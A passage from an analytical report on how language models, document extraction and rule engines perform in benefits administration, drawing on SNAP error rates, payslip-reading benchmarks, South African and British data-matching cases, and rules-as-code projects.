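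That argument depends on knowing how good present practice is, which is harder to establish than it sounds. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, tested a language model that drafts follow-up questions for unemployment claims in Colorado. Quality reviewers preferred the model's questionnaires to the ones the office had sent, but they also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote for the same old claims during the trial without the model. In 750 pairings of adjudicators using the model with adjudicators working alone, they found no clear difference in quality, and the model saved no time on average. The comparison with the historical questionnaires alone would have favored adopting the model.

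The adjudicators may have done better simply because they were in a trial. There were only eight of them, all fairly experienced, so the trial provides little evidence about new staff, although the model did seem to help those whose unaided drafts were weakest. Even if a tool does better than an overworked office's past record, it may not do better than the same staff would with enough time.

### What the 44% figure counts

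Magesh and colleagues also write that 44% of SNAP denials "are incorrect", which would be a very low standard for a machine to beat. They cite a 2023 version of the USDA web page on the case and procedural error rate (CAPER), described earlier. The figure almost certainly comes from the fiscal year 2022 table (USDA Food and Nutrition Service, 2023), which gives a national rate of 44.12%.

That rate also counts errors in notices and procedure. Until fiscal year 2012, USDA published a narrower "negative error rate" for refused and ended cases. It then widened the review to include procedure and renamed the rate, according to a footnote in the Federal Register (2023). Besides the 17% of decisions that were wrong in 2023, USDA found that 18% of notices were inaccurate and 15% were vague or unclear. It also found that agencies acted late in 13% of cases and sent no notice in 7%.

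One case can fail in several ways, so the counts for each type of failure add up to more than the total. Ho and colleagues, who include several members of the Colorado trial team, correctly say the same statistic covers denials handled "improperly or without adequate notice".

The difference between the 44% and 17% figures matters when an agency buys software. If a vendor's model wrongly refuses 30 of every 100 households it turns down, it looks like a clear improvement compared with 44%, but it is much worse than the caseworkers if their rate is 17%. The 17% figure understates caseworkers' errors, though, because it misses families who never got through for an interview.

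The other common measure, SNAP's payment error rate, has a similar flaw. Since 2022 it has counted the entire benefit as an overpayment in cases with certain procedural errors, even if the household was eligible and got the right amount, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Includes Extensive Payment Accuracy System*. For a fair comparison, an agency has to run the model and its staff on the same sample of cases and count wrong decisions separately from late letters.

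Even a 17% error rate is bad, at about one wrong decision in six. If a model really did better on the same cases, there would be a serious argument for using it, and the remaining objection would be about who bears its errors.

### When the same error repeats

Suppose caseworkers wrongly cut the benefit in 6% of 100,000 renewals, and a model does so in 4%. The caseworkers make 6,000 mistakes and the model makes 4,000. If the caseworkers' mistakes are random, a household that complains and gets a second caseworker has a 94% chance of the right result. If all 6,000 households complain once, about 360 will still have the wrong benefit.

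Suppose that the model's 4,000 mistakes all fall on families paid twice a month. The model treats their payslips as fortnightly, so it counts 26 paydays a year instead of 24 and overstates their income by 8%. If they complain and the office runs the payslips through the same model, the error repeats, as it does at the next renewal, and all 4,000 still have the wrong benefit. The model has the lower average error rate, but it leaves eleven times as many families without the money they are owed.

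Repeated errors also make the total number of errors less predictable. For N cases with an average error rate p, the standard deviation of the number of errors is √(Np(1−p)[1+(N−1)ρ]), where ρ is the correlation between the errors in any two cases. With 100,000 cases and a 4% error rate, the expected total is 4,000 and the standard deviation is 62 if errors are independent. If ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 1,960, so a batch with nearly 8,000 errors would be unusual but not extraordinary. An appeals office staffed for 4,000 complaints would fall behind in such a month.

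A single error in an automated check can affect many applicants, as it did in South Africa. The country's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to people without income. The agency checked applicants' bank accounts automatically, and one test treated any deposit as income, so a loan from a cousin could count. According to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The deposit test can't account for the whole fall, because new regulations had also required people to apply online. In January 2025 the High Court held the automated checks unconstitutional, and the government appealed. The deposit test was a fixed rule, but a statistical model that had learned to treat deposits as income would have refused the same people.

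Human errors repeat too. An office that trains everyone from a flawed manual will make the same mistake in every file, and a court or auditor may take years to notice. Caseworkers do differ, though, and when one approves a claim that a colleague refused, a supervisor can see that something is wrong. Supervisors get no such warning from a single model used statewide. But once somebody finds the model's error, the agency can search for every affected case and correct them together, which it could not do with thousands of separate mistakes.

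Before adopting a model, an agency can look for repeated errors by breaking down the error rate by how people are paid, what language they use and what kind of document they send. It can also send each complaint to a caseworker who works from the original papers without seeing the model's answer.

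## Establishing the facts from documents and databases

A benefits office gets most of its facts about a household from papers the claimant sends in and records that other organisations keep. Before a rule engine can use the facts in a document such as a photographed payslip, they must be entered as fields, which are named values such as gross pay of $900 or a household size of three. Clerks used to type these in, but software now does a growing share of the work. Michigan's welfare department uses software to enter figures from SNAP applicants' pay stubs, which staff can then verify, according to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026).

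### From a photograph to a set of fields

When a claimant photographs her payslip, the software first identifies the type of document. It then either converts the image to text using optical character recognition (OCR) or passes it to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The model fills in a list of fields the agency has chosen, such as the employer, the gross pay, the start and end dates of the pay period and the total earned so far this year. Ordinary code then puts the values into a standard format, so that "1.280,00" and "$1,280" become the same number.

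Some fields can't be copied directly from a document. Many payslips don't state how often the employer pays, so the model infers it from the dates. A lease gives the rent for the whole flat, though the claimant may pay only half of it. It is safer to have the model copy only what the document states and leave each inference to code or a caseworker, because an auditor can check a copied figure against the page in seconds.

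*Document extraction to accelerate application processing* (2025), from the US General Services Administration's Public Benefits Studio, describes a prototype that the agency built for benefits offices between October 2024 and May 2025. The team tested it on tax forms and military discharge papers, including photographs of crumpled pages. The prototype shows each value in an editable box beside the image, so a worker can compare the two without opening another file. It correctly identified 99% of W-2 wage forms and all 1099 income forms. The report does not include how often the final version read the figures on those forms correctly, which a buyer would need to know.

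### How accurately models read payslips

One of the closest tests to a benefits office's work was published by OCBC, a bank in Singapore. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares several combinations of software on 120 of the bank's scanned documents. These included 39 payslips in English, Chinese and Indonesian, and the software had to find five fields on each, such as the net pay and the month. The best combination got 189 of the 195 payslip fields right (96.9%). The others, run with the same full process, scored between 80% and 94%.

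A sample of 195 fields is small, and the best combination's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 93% to nearly 99%. The models were compact enough to run on a single graphics processor, and the leading models of late 2026 probably read documents more accurately. But on the same payslips, one choice of software led to 6 errors and another to 39. Across all 120 documents, the common causes of error were poor scans, handwriting and companies' different words for the same thing. OCBC's analysts still check every field because regulators require it.

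Accuracy also varies by field. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models on 750 templated documents, each with a payee, an amount, a date and a bank name. On a scale where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.96 on amounts and 0.79 on dates. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 found nearly every correct date, but returned 686 wrong dates along with 304 right ones. Smaller models trained on the same kind of document matched or beat the commercial systems on dates because they had learned which date to copy. Both commercial models are more than a year old, but choosing the right date matters for payslips, which usually carry at least three.

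Field errors add up across a case. If a case needs 12 fields, each read correctly 99% of the time with independent errors, only about 89% of cases are entirely correct (0.99¹² = 0.886). At the bank's 96.9% accuracy, the figure would be 69%. To get 99% of cases entirely correct, the model could make only about one mistake in 1,200 fields. Real errors tend to cluster, since one blurred photograph can spoil several fields, so the share of entirely correct cases would be somewhat higher than these figures.

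One wrong field can end a benefit. SNAP offices convert pay to a monthly figure by multiplying weekly pay by 4.3 and fortnightly pay by 2.15, so a household of three that earns $900 every two weeks has a monthly income of $1,935. If the model reads every digit on the payslip correctly but records the pay as weekly, the rule engine calculates $3,870. The federal gross income limit for a household of that size is a little under $3,000 a month, so the office would refuse a family whose income is about $1,000 below the limit. In states with a higher limit, the family might still get a benefit, but a much smaller one.

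Arithmetic can expose a mistake about how often someone is paid. If a $900 payslip is dated 3 June and shows $9,900 earned so far this year, that is 11 payments in 22 weeks, which fits fortnightly pay. Weekly pay would have come to $19,800. But a weekly-paid worker who started the job in mid-March would also have earned $9,900, so the office still has to ask the claimant.

### Confidence scores and cross-checks

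The agency would gain little from the software if staff had to retype every document. It therefore needs software that can abstain, meaning that it sends doubtful fields to a person and accepts the rest. This works only if wrong readings get lower confidence scores than right ones.

Asking a model how sure it is of what it has read does not work well. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, had two models read invoices and advertising order forms and state their confidence in each value. A randomly chosen correct value had a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one between 55% and 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Running each document five times and counting how often the answers agreed did no better, and this method cannot catch a misreading that comes out the same on every run.

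Checks from outside the model did much better, raising the figure to between 0.91 and nearly 1. Jin and colleagues used three kinds:

- Legibility. The software looks for the value in a separate OCR transcript, since a figure that appears nowhere on the page is probably an invention. It also measures image quality at that spot and looks for characters that are easy to confuse, such as 5 and S.
- Position. The software compares where the value sits with where the same field sits on similar documents. On a payslip, this could catch a model that copied the year-to-date total instead of the current pay.
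- Consistency. The software tests whether dates are valid and whether net pay plus tax equals gross pay, and compares the value with a second model's reading.

With these checks, the system could pass 49–72% of fields without human review while keeping the error rate among those fields at 10% or less. If it relied on the models' own confidence instead, it could pass at most 7%. An error rate of 10% is far too high for benefit payments, and a stricter target would let fewer fields through.

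*Beyond Logprobs* (2026) compares two readings of the same document. In one, the model looks for each field by name. In the other, it surveys the whole page and lists its values. Of the fields in the highest confidence band, 99.1% were correct, compared with about 73% of all fields. According to the paper, this effort is worthwhile because a silently wrong value is more dangerous than a missing one. The same is true in a benefits office, where a blank income field stops the case until somebody fills it in, but a wrong income goes straight into the calculation.

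A confidence score that separates correct readings from wrong ones may still not be the probability that a reading is correct. In *Automated Population-Level Audit Assurance via AI-Based Document Intelligence* (2026), software read credit card statements almost perfectly but gave its readings an average confidence of 0.78. An office that treated 0.78 as a 78% chance of being correct would recheck many correct readings. Staff can calibrate the score by checking a sample of the office's own documents, grouping the fields by score and calculating the share of each group that was read correctly.

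A confidence threshold that meets its accuracy target on one set of documents can miss it on another. *Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records with a Fine-Tuned Vision-Language Model* (2026) describes a model trained on one type of record, whose internal probabilities separated right from wrong readings well. The lowest threshold that gave 99% accuracy on one set of pages let through 70% of a fresh set at 98.7% accuracy, and accuracy varied between villages. That shortfall was small, but it could be larger if a benefits office set its threshold on printed payslips from large employers and then applied it to handwritten notes from a market stallholder.

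### Setting the threshold from the cost of each error

Let p be the calibrated probability that a reading is right, L the loss if the office uses a wrong reading, and c the cost of having a person check it. Using an unchecked reading costs (1 − p) × L on average, so a check is worth its cost whenever p is below 1 − c/L.

Suppose a check takes three minutes of a caseworker's time at $40 an hour, which is $2. Misreading the cook's pay costs her $162 a month and could go unnoticed for six months, until her next renewal, so L is $972. The threshold is 1 − 2/972, or 99.8%. If a misspelt employer's name takes $10 of staff time to correct, its threshold is only 80%. A single threshold for the whole document would waste checks on the name or let through too many errors in the pay.

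Checkers also miss some wrong readings. If they catch only 80% of them, each check is worth less, and the threshold for the cook's pay falls slightly, to 99.7%. Wrongly withholding money can do more harm than the dollar amount suggests, because a family that loses $162 a month may fall behind on the rent. If the office counts each dollar wrongly withheld as three, the threshold rises to 99.9%. Officials should choose that multiplier openly, because otherwise a vendor's default will apply.

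The rule engine can reduce the number of checks by calculating the benefit from each reading when two readings of a field disagree. If the amount is the same, nobody needs to check the field before payment. If one reading would cut or end the benefit, a person should compare that reading with the document, whatever the score.

An agency needs to check many fields to show that a system meets a threshold this strict. If staff check n of the fields that the software passed and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 0.2% therefore takes about 1,500 checked fields with no errors. The bank's 195 payslip fields would have been too few even if all of them had been right.

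The claimant can also check the model's reading, since she knows more about her pay than anyone in the office. When she uploads a payslip, the website can show her the image with the words "We read this as $900 every two weeks. Is that right?" But people tend to accept an answer that is already filled in, so for the most important fields it is better to ask "How often does this employer pay you?" first and then compare her answer with the model's. If they differ, a caseworker looks at the payslip. Her answer does not replace the document where the law requires proof, but it can reveal a misreading before the rule engine uses it.

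### South Africa's bank checks

Unlike a payslip, which shows that the money is wages, a bank statement often gives only an amount and a name, so software can copy every deposit correctly and still get the account holder's income wrong. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant had this flaw because its test counted any deposit as income. The agency refused anyone whose deposits exceeded R624 in a month, and it also checked applicants against government databases. The regulations barred new evidence on appeal, so applicants could not then show that a deposit was a loan or money held for a neighbour.

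In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the Gauteng High Court held that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. Other financial support counts only if it is regular and the person has a legal right to it, so a loan from a cousin does not count. Judge Leonard Twala struck down the database check as well as the bank check. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on the unemployment insurance, student aid and tax registers after their circumstances had changed. The challengers cited a 2021 estimate by a university research unit that outdated employment records had led the agency to refuse 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people.

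The National Treasury argued that no other method could prove income as reliably for so many applicants. It also argued that leaving out loans and gifts would raise the cost by up to R60 billion a year, and that appeals could correct mistakes. Twala agreed that the state must guard against abuse, but found that it was using inaccurate checks to keep the number of recipients down. The appeals argument was weak, since the state conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. Twala let the agency keep a question on the application form about all money received in the past month, including gifts. An agency may therefore ask about every deposit, as long as it works out which ones are income.

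The government's appeal suspended the order (Daily Maverick, 2026). At the hearing on 25 August 2026, the government said expanding the SRD grant as ordered would cost up to R139 billion a year, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. About 8 million people receive the grant. The Supreme Court of Appeal reserved judgment, and the social development department was still waiting for it on 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*).

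### Britain's travel records

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, also pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants must normally live in the UK, and HMRC had no reliable way to tell when they left. In 2024 it ran a pilot with the Home Office, which holds passenger details that airlines collect. The Home Office picked out claimants who seemed to have been abroad for more than 12 weeks. HMRC then removed anyone whose payroll record suggested a current job in Britain, suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them for proof of residence.

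HMRC found 61% of those claims ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries, and treated the pilot as a success. But it had also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how a larger rollout, which began in August 2025, made this worse. HMRC had no experienced staff available and judged the payroll check too complicated for the temporary staff it used instead, so it moved the check to the end of the process. The Home Office search now covered five years instead of one, which HMRC had not planned and did not notice until later. If someone had travelled to any of most European countries, HMRC sent them a 14-page form with 73 questions, up from 14 questions in the pilot.

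By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants. By April 2026 it had found 9,010 of them (38%) ineligible and had cleared 14,156 (59%) after an enquiry or through the payroll check. The remaining cases were still open. HMRC came to accept confirmation by telephone, so it may have cleared some people who had left Britain. It also ended payments to people who did not reply, so some of those it counted as ineligible may still have lived there.

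The travel data recorded intended journeys, including some that were never made. The Detail's *'Disastrous' anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that HMRC treated families as emigrants because of airline bookings they had never used. The data also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and came home by ferry appeared not to have returned. The same happened to people in Northern Ireland who flew back to Dublin and drove across the border. HMRC had known that the data could not establish where someone lived. It told the auditors that staff, not software, made each decision to suspend payments. This protected few families, because the procedure was to stop payments as soon as an enquiry opened.

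HMRC stopped opening new enquiries at the end of October. It brought back a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, and gave the remaining claimants four more weeks to reply. By the end of December it had finished 93% of the enquiries into eligible claimants, which left roughly 1,000 families waiting into the new year. HMRC paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people by April 2026. When the scheme restarted in March 2026, HMRC ran the payroll check first, added ferry and rail records, shortened the form and gave claimants at least a month to reply before suspending anything.

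HMRC did use the travel data to find thousands of ineligible claims that it might otherwise have paid for years, and it estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. Asking claimants before stopping their payments would have used up little of that saving. At about £27 a week for a first child and £18 for a second, one more month of payments to all 9,010 ineligible claimants would have cost between £1.1 million and £1.8 million, depending on whether they had one child or two. More than 14,000 eligible families could then have kept their payments while HMRC made its enquiries.

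### What to ask the claimant

In both countries, an agency treated a mismatch between two records as proof. An agency should treat a mismatch only as a reason to ask a question, never as a finding. The database may be out of date, describe someone else with the same name, or accurately record something the law does not count, such as a loan. The claimant's circumstances may have changed recently, or she may have given a false answer. The two records alone do not show which explanation is correct.

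Before writing to a claimant about a mismatch, the agency should search the records it already holds. HMRC did search its payroll data, but too late. If the mismatch had remained after an earlier search, HMRC could have written something like this: "An airline sent us your details for a flight from Belfast to Málaga on 3 July 2024. We have no record of a flight home. Did you take this flight? If so, when and how did you come back? We will keep paying your Child Benefit while we wait for your answer."

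Those sentences give the claimant the source, the date and the gap in the record, so she can see that this was the holiday she cancelled. A general demand to prove that she lives in Britain would have sent her looking for bank statements and a doctor's letter. The letter should be in a language she reads, and should also state what evidence would settle the matter, how she can reply by phone, online or in person, when the deadline is, and what will happen if she doesn't answer. A language model could draft it from the two records, as in the Colorado trial of follow-up questions, and a caseworker should check the details before sending it.

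For a bank deposit, the agency can give the claimant the amount and date and ask whether the money was wages, a loan, a gift, money held for someone else, or something else. The rule engine can then apply the legal definition of income to the answer. If the question were "Did you fail to report income?", an honest claimant who had borrowed the money might not know how to answer.

Some people won't reply because they have moved, can't read the letter or are in hospital. The agency should try again by another channel before it suspends a payment. If it eventually has to stop the payment, it should record the reason as "no reply" so that nobody later counts the case as fraud. It should also store the answers it does receive next to the record that prompted the question. Otherwise the next match will produce another letter about the same cancelled flight.

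## Applying eligibility rules exactly

Once an office has the facts about a household, it can calculate the benefit in three ways. It can give the facts to a language model and ask for the amount. It can run a rule engine that programmers wrote from the regulations. Or it can use a language model to help write the rules, have people test them, and then run the engine without the model. SNAP's arithmetic is short enough to do by hand, so the cook from the earlier examples can be the test case for all three.

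### The cook's benefit, step by step

In October 2026 the cook earns $1,280 a month. She and her sister rent a flat for $1,024, utilities included, and each pays half. The sisters buy and prepare food separately, so under SNAP rules the cook and her two children are a household of three. No one in the household is disabled or aged 60 or over.

SNAP assumes that a household can spend 30% of its net income on food. The household's benefit is the maximum for its size minus that amount. Net income is income after deductions, which *SNAP Benefits 2026* lists as 20% of earnings, a standard deduction, dependent care, some medical costs, child support paid and excess shelter costs. The shelter deduction is the amount by which housing costs exceed half of the income left after the other deductions, up to a cap. For a household of three, USDA's memorandum of August 2026 sets the maximum benefit at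 $808, the standard deduction at $217 and the shelter cap at $769.

| Step | Pay of $1,280 | Pay misread as $1,820 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross income (limit $2,960) | $1,280 | $1,820 |
| Subtract 20% of earnings | $1,024 | $1,456 |
| Subtract the $217 standard deduction | $807 | $1,239 |
| Halve the result | $403.50 | $619.50 |
| Shelter deduction: $512 minus that half, never below zero | $108.50 | $0 |
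| Net income (limit $2,277) | $698.50 | $1,239 |
| 30% of net income, rounded up | $210 | $372 |
| Benefit: $808 minus that | $598 | $436 |

She is entitled to $598, and the misread payslip costs her $162 of that. Each extra dollar of pay cuts her benefit by 36 cents while she has a shelter deduction, and by 24 cents once the deduction runs out at about $1,551 of pay.

An officer with a calculator could do this calculation in five minutes. SNAP is hard because it has many such rules, the rules have exceptions, and the figures change every October. With the previous year's figures (a maximum of $785 and a standard deduction of $209), the same steps give $571, and nothing in the working looks wrong.

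### Asking a language model for the amount

A leading model of late 2026 would very probably answer $598 if given the facts and the current figures. Finding the right rules, asking for missing facts and combining many provisions at once are harder.

*TaxLab*, a benchmark from Columbia University's DAPLab, tests models on US federal tax returns. Some facts about each of its 55 invented taxpayers are held back, and the model has to ask a simulated taxpayer for them. It can also consult a fixed library of official guidance. Of the nine models tested, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 most often got every checked field right, on 64.0% of returns. Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score on individual fields, 91.9%, and reached the correct final outcome on 81.8% of returns. Errors were concentrated in certain parts of the return. Opus 5.5's error rate on the deduction for medical and dental costs was 5.2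 times its average. SNAP also has a medical deduction, for older and disabled people.

A year earlier, the best models in *TaxCalcBench* (2025) got fewer than a third of returns right. The two tests differ, so the gap doesn't measure progress exactly. *TaxCalcBench* also found that many wrong returns were off by only a few dollars, mostly because the models applied percentage brackets instead of the official lookup table.

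The testing firm Vals AI runs *Public Benefits Bench*, which grades answers to 459 SNAP scenarios against marking guides that SNAP experts have checked. By 12 October 2026 it had scored 50 models, and Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%. The scenarios resemble questions a claimant might ask, such as whether to report a cut in hours, so the score measures guidance more than arithmetic. In an analysis from June, accuracy fell where household composition, deductions and state limits interacted. Letting a model ask follow-up questions raised the average score by about 24.5 points, while web search alone raised it by only 4.5, so missing facts about the household were apparently a bigger obstacle than missing law.

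These scores will probably rise. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino put one difficult question about SNAP's asset limits to about 45 models and found that newer ones did markedly better than older ones. But even a model that was right 99% of the time would give the wrong amount to 1,000 of every 100,000 households, and nobody would know which. An engine with correct rules would get all of them right, in under a millisecond each, whereas Opus 5 took half an hour per question on the Vals AI test and cost $3.95 each time.

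*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) proposes that an organisation offering an automated tax adviser should be accountable for its errors, and calculates the price at which such a service would break even. A benefits agency has a much weaker incentive to be accurate, because when its software underpays the cook, she bears the loss until somebody finds the error.

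### Rules with exceptions inside exceptions

Benefit law contains many rules with exceptions that have their own exceptions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested models on 225 cases built around such rules, some from British immigration law and some from invented statutes. In one invented statute, spacecraft crew need a licence and 500 flight hours. People aged 60 or over are exempt, except on orbital missions, and anyone with 1,000 flight hours is exempt in all cases.

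In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 refused a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours every time it ran the case, apparently treating the exemption for veterans as dependent on age. Simpson and colleagues took the seven cases the model had failed and reran each one ten times. The model got all 70 attempts wrong, so a majority vote among runs would not have corrected any of the cases. A prompt that told the model to consider each exemption separately cut the wrongful refusals from seven to four, but it also produced 20 wrongful approvals.

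By April most of those errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed and nobody had announced an update. The change would help someone like the 59-year-old, but an agency that tested and approved a rented model in March would have been running something different in April, and the next unannounced change could make it worse. The company behind the study makes the engine that was compared with the models, and the engine scored perfectly because it runs the same rules that define the right answers. The change in the models' scores doesn't depend on either fact.

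### Why identical runs differ

When a language model's temperature (the setting for randomness) is zero, it should always pick the most probable fragment of text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the model's output can still vary between runs.

The main reason, according to the lab's article quoted by Willison (2025), is the varying load on the server. A provider processes many customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on demand. Computers round off as they go through a long sum, so a different batch size can change the order of the additions and therefore the last few digits. Usually this doesn't affect the output. But when two fragments are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher, and everything the model writes afterward may differ. The lab has published code to remove the problem, but an agency that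 rents a model can't install it on the provider's servers.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these shifts and found that they barely affect fragments with a probability near 0 or 1 but strongly affect those between 0.2 and 0.8. Difficult claims, where the model is less sure, are therefore more exposed to this variation than easy ones. If a model gives the right amount for a complicated case 70% of the time and the same wrong amount otherwise, two families with identical facts would get different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3).

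Some newer models don't let the operator set the temperature, or ignore the setting. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports giving DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 the same problem twice with the temperature at zero. The model reached the same correct answer both times, but the workings differed, and their lengths were about 13% apart. An agency that reran the model for an appeal could get the same benefit amount with a different explanation, and would have to decide which explanation to put before the judge.

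Most measurements of how often a model gives different outputs for the same input come from small, older models. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found distinct outputs in about 24% of runs with OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini and 9% with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, both at temperature zero. Many of those differences were only in wording. An agency considering a current model should run its own claims through it repeatedly and count how often the benefit amount changes.

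### Answers that depend on how the claimant writes

A model that reads a claimant's messages can respond to legally irrelevant features of them. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, added the same question to the end of 8,011 real chatbot conversations. The questions on benefits gave every fact relevant to eligibility and asked for a yes or no. Because these facts were identical each time, any difference in the answers had to come from the earlier conversation.

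Both models in the study, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B, were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they qualified. The earlier conversations were about unrelated subjects, and some users may have stated their gender, so an eligibility chatbot might show a larger or smaller effect. Larger and newer models may also behave differently. An applicant's writing style can't influence a rule engine, because the engine has no field for it. An office can also keep writing style from affecting a language model by passing it only the confirmed facts, but a rule engine could then do the calculation instead.

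### Writing the law as code

Rules as code means writing law or policy as executable rules, each traceable to its legal source. The Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a report from Georgetown University, uses a definition from the OECD, the club of mostly rich countries, under which the coded version is itself official. In practice most coded rules are somebody's translation of the official text. The cook's shelter deduction might look like this:

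```
excess_shelter_deduction
  source:     7 CFR 273.9(d)(6)(ii)
  in force:   1 October 2026 to 30 September 2027
  rule:       housing costs minus half of the income left
              after other deductions; at least $0, at most $769
  exception:  no upper limit if a member is disabled
              or aged 60 or over
```

A lawyer who has never programmed can compare this with the regulation. An auditor can see why the cook got $108.50.

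OpenFisca, a free platform that French government economists started in 2011, stores formulas separately from the amounts they use and gives each amount a start date. The formula for the shelter deduction can stay the same while the cap changes every October, and the engine can still calculate what the household was owed two years ago. PolicyEngine, a nonprofit, models the US and UK tax and benefit systems on a framework based on OpenFisca. Researchers and campaigners can use it to see how a proposed reform would affect poverty or a particular family.

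PolicyEngine is also used to test language models. Max Ghenis (2026), in *PolicyBench v2*, asked four models from 2025 and early 2026 for 14 tax and benefit results on each of 100 households. Without tools, they came within 10% of the answer 62% to 72% of the time. Three of them were also tested with access to PolicyEngine and scored 100%. That score was almost guaranteed, because the answers came from PolicyEngine and the scoring script took the tool's result directly. Documentation for the current version of PolicyEngine's *PolicyBench* describes those answers as reference outputs, "not administrative truth". A model that can call a calculator avoids arithmetic mistakes, but the household is still owed the amount set by law, even if the calculator returns a different one.

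Catala, a programming language from the French research institute Inria, is designed to follow the structure of legal text. Statutes tend to state a general rule and put the exceptions elsewhere, sometimes many articles later. In Catala, a programmer and a lawyer work through the statute together and write each piece of code beside the article it implements, so the code for an exception can go where the legislature put the exception. If two exceptions apply to a case and no rule ranks them, the program stops with an error, so the lawyers know that somebody has to settle the conflict. Catala's developers used it to code French family benefits and found a bug in the official software.

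Outsiders can't read the code that agencies use to determine SNAP or Medicaid eligibility. According to the Digital Benefits Network, no US government agency publishes its eligibility code as open source.

### When exact software is exactly wrong

In April 2023 US states began to renew or end people's Medicaid coverage again, after three years in which pandemic rules had kept nearly everyone enrolled. Before a state sends anyone a renewal form, it must check the data it already holds and renew those who still qualify. It has to do this for each person, because a child can often qualify at an income well above the parent's limit.

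Many states' systems instead checked eligibility for the household as a whole. When the system could not confirm the mother's eligibility from its data, it sent a form for the whole family. If nobody returned it, the children lost their insurance too, even though the state already had the information needed to renew their coverage. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid wrote to every state about this in August 2023. By 21 September, 29 states and the District of Columbia had reported the fault, and the agency announced that nearly 500,000 people, many of them children, would get their coverage back.

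The systems had no random element, and they applied the wrong rule to every family of that kind. Testing the systems on one invented family, with a mother over the limit and a child under it, would have exposed the fault before the renewals started.

In August 2024, federal judge Waverly Crenshaw ruled in the class action *A.M.C. v. Smith* that Tennessee's Medicaid programme had violated federal Medicaid law, due process and the rights of disabled people. He wrote that getting coverage a person is entitled to should not require "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering". The state's eligibility system, which Deloitte and other contractors had built at a cost of more than $400 million, sometimes failed to load the data it needed, assigned people to the wrong households and reached wrong decisions.

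Under the SNAP formula, grouping people into the wrong household can greatly reduce their benefit. Suppose the cook's sister earns $1,900 a month and a system wrongly puts everyone in the flat into one household of four. Gross income becomes $3,180, the shelter deduction disappears, and the benefit is $328 for four people instead of $598 for three.

### Letting a model draft the rules

Writing thousands of rules by hand is slow, and states have to update them whenever the law changes. A language model could do much of the drafting, and people could check the rules before any household's benefit depended on them. If the model got one rule in 100 wrong in a programme with 300 rules, reviewers would have about three mistakes to find. If a model instead decided cases with the same error rate, the office would have to check every case for mistakes at each renewal.

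The Digital Benefits Network and Georgetown's Massive Data Institute tested drafting with OpenAI's GPT-4o on SNAP and Medicaid policy from seven states, in experiments that ended in February 2025. Without policy documents, the model got none of the states' income and asset limits right, though it scored 100% on citizenship and work requirements, which are more likely to be the same everywhere. Supplying the documents largely fixed this. But when the researchers asked the model to identify the rules itself, its output changed with the wording of the request. The output became dependable only when they gave the model a handmade template listing the rules to fill in.

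Asking for finished software produced worse results. A short request produced code that gave incorrect results, and a detailed request that named the faults in that code produced partly correct results. The researchers also tried working in stages, from policy to summary to plain-language logic to code, but errors from each stage carried over into the next and the final program did not run. They also warn about limits that depend on other facts, such as an income test that changes if someone in the household is elderly or disabled, because a draft that misses the connection will refuse people who qualify.

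GPT-4o dates from 2024 and current models write much better code, so a repeat of the last experiment would probably go better. But even a newer model can't recall an income limit that a state changed after the model's training, so somebody will always have to supply the current document.

Later projects focus on tying each rule to its source. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) used a language model to turn California's food assistance manual into formal rules, then used those rules to check the explanations in 50 appeal cases. It puts traceability ahead of legal completeness, which suits checking letters but would leave gaps in a calculator. TaxLab's answer key has 3,142 rules, each filling one field on a tax form and citing one official source, and an accountant validated every rule against its citation. This shows that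 rule-by-rule review is feasible at the scale of a large benefit programme.

Simpson and colleagues describe a system in which a language model drafts rules in a restricted format with a citation for each, the rules must pass test cases written by subject experts, and an engine then runs them without the model. Their evaluation on 225 cases doesn't measure how well the model drafts rules, because the engine used reference rules prepared for the benchmark.

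### Testing the rules

Most errors in coded rules appear at boundaries, so each threshold needs a test case on either side. For a household of three, one test should have gross pay of $2,960 and another $2,961, the amount at which federal rules end the benefit. The shelter cap starts to limit the cook's deduction at housing costs of $1,172.50. Testers have to check the deduction there as well as her final benefit, because rounding gives a benefit of $796 at both $1,172 and $1,174 and could hide a mistake. They should also test the exception for households with a disabled member. At housing costs of $1,500, her benefit should be $796 under the cap and $808 if one of the children is disabled.

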